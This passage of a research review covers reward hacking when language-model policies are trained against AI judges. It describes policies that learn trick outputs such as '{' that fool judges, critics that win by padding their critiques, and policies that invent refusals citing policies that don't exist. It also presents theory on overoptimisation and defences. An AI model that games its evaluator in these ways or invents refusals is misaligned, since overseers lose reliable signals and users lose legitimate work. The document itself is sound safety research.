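The safest way to avoid relying on a fallible gold evaluator is to study reward hacking on problems with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, does this with competition-style maths problems. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge did not see the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results. The reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

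Kenton and colleagues then had the same policy also play a critic, which read each solution and argued against it before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
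| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 45% of the difference between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in these runs and used only half of each batch to train the solver. This slower training might explain some of the extra stability, but it wouldn't explain the higher peak.

A critic seems well suited to catching invented refusals, since it would earn reward for telling the judge that the cited policy doesn't exist. Nobody has tested this. The judge would still have to decide whom to believe, and a critic can exploit a judge too. When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not it was right. They had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a real error.

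## Why high average accuracy says little about the highest-scoring outputs

A judge's static accuracy is measured on the kind of responses a policy normally writes, but training reinforces the responses the judge scores highest. If those responses are rare at the start of training, even severe errors on them barely affect the judge's average accuracy.

### A judge that is 98% accurate until the policy changes

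Before planting any tricks, Lyu and colleagues had their policy attempt 21,845 problems eight times each. Of the 174,760 responses, 19 (about 0.01%) matched one of the 14 trick patterns. A judge that accepted every trick would lose only about a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy on these responses.

One of their judges, the fine-tuned answer checker that had led to collapse in Huang and colleagues' runs, was 97.9% accurate on 1,000 of the policy's own responses, half of them correct. But it also accepts "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, so if the policy ends up writing nothing else, the judge's accuracy falls to 37%.

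The table shows the cases in between. It assumes that 16.6% of the policy's other responses are still correct, as on the hard problems, and that the judge misjudges 2.1% of correct responses and 2.1% of wrong ones.

| Outputs that are "{" | Judge's accuracy | Outputs accepted | Outputs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 18% | 17% |
| 1% | 97% | 18% | 16% |
| 10% | 92% | 23% | 15% |
| 50% | 67% | 41% | 8% |
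| 100% | 37% | 63% | 0% |

Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between judges either. On the policy's ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.7% and the small xVerify judge scored 98.5%. But Qwen accepts the trick response "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, while xVerify accepts any given trick on at most 0.4%.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Some errors really do average out. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward for a response that deserves $r^*$ (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) as

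$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR})\, r^*$$

where FNR is the false-negative rate. This holds if errors depend only on whether the response is correct. The first term cancels within a GRPO group, and the factor in brackets, which statisticians call Youden's index or $J$, scales what is left.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training. Let $p$ be the share of wrong responses to a prompt, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards and $\eta$ the learning rate. In their idealised model of GRPO,

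$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Wrong responses disappear during training as long as $J$ is positive, though more slowly when $J$ is smaller. If $J$ is negative, they become dominant. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on programming problems with randomly corrupted rewards and found that the outcome changed at a $J$ of zero, as predicted. Even when $J$ is positive, real runs don't always recover fully. Gupta and Joshi note that the policies in this experiment scored 14.6 to 16.0 at a $J$ of 0.3, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

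Policies exploited the fine-tuned judge from the earlier example in all three runs on hard problems, even though its $J$ is about 0.96 on ordinary responses. By this theory, a judge with that $J$ should train a policy almost as well as an answer key. Even if every wrong response were "{", $J$ would still be positive, at about $0.98 - 0.63 = 0.35$, because the judge rewards a correct answer more than "{".

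The theory probably leaves out how much easier the bracket is to learn. The equation treats each prompt separately and lets the policy shift probability from wrong answers to correct ones. A correct answer requires solving the particular problem, while the same bracket works on most problems. Rewarding it on one prompt makes it more likely on all the others. Gupta and Joshi list the lack of a theory of such exploitable errors as the largest gap in the field.

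$J$ can also score answers too low. Egashira and colleagues used a rule that rejected every correct answer written in English, so the initial false-negative rate was nearly 100%. Their Qwen policy switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. In another test, the rule accepted wrong answers close to the true value, and accuracy levelled off. When they halved the accepted range to cover only values on one side of the truth, the rule made fewer errors but the trained policies did worse. The one-sided reward seems to have taught the policies to overestimate or underestimate.

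Systematic errors don't always give the policy something to learn. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests, rather than language-model judges, that let some faulty programs through. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of false positives didn't grow during training in any of the three model families. One likely reason is that the bugs a weak test misses differ from problem to problem, so no single habit earns undeserved reward on all of them.

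### What selection does to errors at the top

Much of the theory goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large reward model as the true measure of quality, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised policies against the imitations. The true score rose at first and then fell while the imitation's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

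$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since extended this kind of law to include the amount of preference data behind the proxy.

Independent random noise can't easily explain the fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then responses that score 2 points above the mean are, on average, 1 point above it in true quality, and those that score 4 points above are 2 points above in true quality. Selecting for higher scores raises average quality by only half as much as the score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error must be involved.

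Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which part of the scale matters most. They rank responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by true quality, and let $q(u)$ be the true rank of a response that the judge places at $u$. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy's average true rank is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to responses near the top of the judge's ranking, and this concentration increases as the penalty weakens. The table applies the formula to four imaginary judges at $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.02$. These settings move the policy about as far in KL divergence as picking the best of 9 and the best of 49 responses, respectively.

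| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Average true rank, like best of 9 | Like best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Reverses the order of the top 10% | 99% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reverses the order of the bottom 90% | 19% | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Puts the worst 1% at the very top | 98% | 0.81 | 0.60 |

Under strong selection, the judge that ranks four out of five pairs incorrectly produces a nearly perfect policy, because it is right about the best responses. The judge in the last row ranks 98% of pairs correctly, but its policy is barely better than the 0.50 average expected without training. Under weaker selection, the 98% judge produces the better policy, so errors about the best responses outweigh other errors only when selection is strong enough.

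The model assumes that the judge's score depends only on true quality. This assumption fails when a real judge accepts "{" but rejects another wrong answer that is no worse.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 refine rubrics by finding what separates two strong responses, then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the refined rubrics. Refining with one pair from a weaker model barely changed the policy's win rate on medical questions, from 21.7% to 22.4%. One pair from a stronger model raised it to 26.5%, and four varied pairs of strong responses raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the comparisons used to calculate these win rates. The HealthBench score rose less, from 0.30 to 0.35.

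Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved a related result for right-or-wrong answers. They draw responses from a model until one scores above a threshold, then raise the threshold. Let $\pi$ be the model's accuracy, and let $s$ be how many times more readily a correct response reaches the highest scores than a wrong one does. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1 - \pi)}$$

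For a model that is right 20% of the time, the limit is 80% if $s$ is 16 and 50% if $s$ is 4. If a wrong response is four times as likely as a correct one to reach the top scores, the limit is 6%, and selection makes the model less accurate. Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ responses leads to the same limit as $N$ grows.

A developer can't determine $s$ from the results of light selection. Dorner and colleagues proved that any such results are consistent with both a judge whose final accuracy is zero and one whose final accuracy is perfect. On GSM8K, selection with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as judges gave the same accuracy for small numbers of samples and differed only with more. Stroebl et al. (2026), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from false positives outweighed the benefit of trying again.

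Dorner and colleagues suggest that the same limit might apply to reinforcement learning. They proved that with a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal policy approaches the starting policy's accepted responses, in their original proportions, as the KL penalty goes to zero. Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy would then rarely produce tricks, because they would make up less than 0.1% of its accepted responses. But GRPO doesn't have to preserve those proportions. In Rad and colleagues' model, one kind of response eventually crowds out the rest, and in the runs that collapsed, that response was a trick.

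### Whether a KL penalty can contain the damage

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep the policy to outputs that the judge scores more accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

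Suppose the judge overrates one in a million of the original policy's responses by 1,000 points. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10 points, at a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.08. If the distribution of the judge's errors has a heavy enough tail, the average reward can grow without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero and quality does not improve.

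The proof doesn't apply directly to most judges, because their scores have a maximum. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, using a trick in 1% of responses can add at most 0.01 to the average reward, so a policy has to use it often to gain much. Kwa and colleagues also found that two open reward models appeared to have light tails. The best string from their search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13, for a gain of about 0.02.

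Light tails guarantee good results only if the errors are independent of quality. In a hypothetical case, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores responses perfectly when they are more than one standard deviation from average quality, but adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. About 3 responses in ten million score above 5 because they are that good, while about 5 in a thousand are mediocre responses that score above 5 because of a large positive error, so almost all responses with scores that high are mediocre.

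In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

### Specifying human values through a judge

These results bear on a dispute about whether developers can tell a machine what people value. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, had stressed how hard it would be to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened this reason for pessimism, because anyone could ask it about an outcome and get roughly the judgment of an ordinary person. He claimed only that a usable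 specification had turned out to be easier to get than the MIRI writers had suggested, not that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, both of MIRI, replied that they had never expected a highly capable AI to misunderstand human values. They had thought it would be difficult to make the AI act on those values. Barnett's post had already separated these two problems, so much of the disagreement was over what MIRI had predicted.

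*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007), one of the disputed texts, describes selection by a flawed evaluator. It imagines a device that resets time until an outcome meets the user's condition. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from it, and the building explodes, throwing her far away. Dorner and colleagues analysed the same procedure, drawing again until the evaluator accepts. GPT-4 would be a far better evaluator than a measure of distance and would reject the explosion. Whether it would be good enough depends on what share of the futures it accepts are good, which its judgment of ordinary cases doesn't show.

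The documented cases therefore support Barnett's premise more than the conclusion someone might draw from it. Most of the judges were accurate on ordinary responses, but many policies still learned to exploit them. This doesn't show that models are worse judges than people, since people can also be fooled and nobody ran the same training against a human panel.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against building agents that aim for a high evaluation in two 2022 posts, *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* and *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs*. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about being judged hard-working. The second child has a reason to look for ways to fool the parent and gets better at it with age, while the first has no such reason, even if the parent is easy to fool. On this view, developers can't make an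 evaluator robust fast enough to keep up with an agent that is trying to fool it, so they should aim for agents that value what is being evaluated rather than the evaluation.

A policy can exploit a judge without wanting a high score. Similarly, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever behaviour preceded it and need not become the agent's goal. GRPO would reinforce "{" whether or not the policy had any notion of a judge. Under Turner's proposal, developers would still need a way to instil the better motive, because the training signal has to come from some evaluator.

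In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues hypothesize more generally that because a score reduces the many dimensions of human aims to one, very different responses must receive the same score, and training moves towards whichever is easiest to produce. They expect this to get worse as models become more capable, and consider fixed benchmarks and one-off patches insufficient. Gao and colleagues' results don't fully support the hypothesis, because a policy five times larger exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one did.

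### Outputs that training never reaches

One objection is that training can only reinforce what the policy writes, and doesn't search for the highest-scoring text that could exist. In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs support the objection, since the judge had serious flaws but the policy almost never wrote anything that triggered them.

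The protection this gives depends on the size of the run. A trick that the policy writes once in a million responses has about a 7% chance of appearing in one of Lyu and colleagues' 76,800-response runs, and about a 98% chance of appearing in the roughly 3.7 million responses that Huang and colleagues' policy wrote before it collapsed. A single appearance usually isn't enough for the policy to exploit a trick, though each reward makes the next one more likely. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a trick before it counted as exploited.

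A policy can find a broad flaw in a judge more easily than one triggered only by particular strings. As a check, Lyu and colleagues rigged a judge to accept any answer outside the required answer box. The policy was exploiting this flaw by step 150, after about 300 such answers.

The outputs a policy can reach also change during training, so sampling the starting policy can't reveal every flaw in the judge that the policy could later exploit. The invented refusals, for example, became fully effective only after at least 700 steps.

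The argument about average accuracy holds even if the policy never reaches the true maximum. In the table of hypothetical judges, the damage in the last row comes from responses that the starting policy already writes 1% of the time.

### Patching known flaws

Developers can also fix a judge's flaws as they find them, which has worked in some experiments. Li and colleagues' hardened judge prevented every collapse in their repeated runs, and DeepSeek kept retraining its proof judge as the policy improved. Targeted repairs can also take little effort. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of software tests in the study of leaky tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

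The evidence is thin, though. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick a policy had used to get high scores in one run, the policy switched to another within 20 steps of the point where the first had appeared.

A developer can patch a judge successfully without removing every flaw, because a trick spreads only if it earns more reward than the policy's other responses. This helps explain why policies exploited Lyu and colleagues' judges on hard problems but not on easy ones. The less often a policy can earn the reward without exploiting the judge, the more thoroughly the judge needs patching, so a judge that is safe on one set of problems can become exploitable when the developer moves to harder ones.
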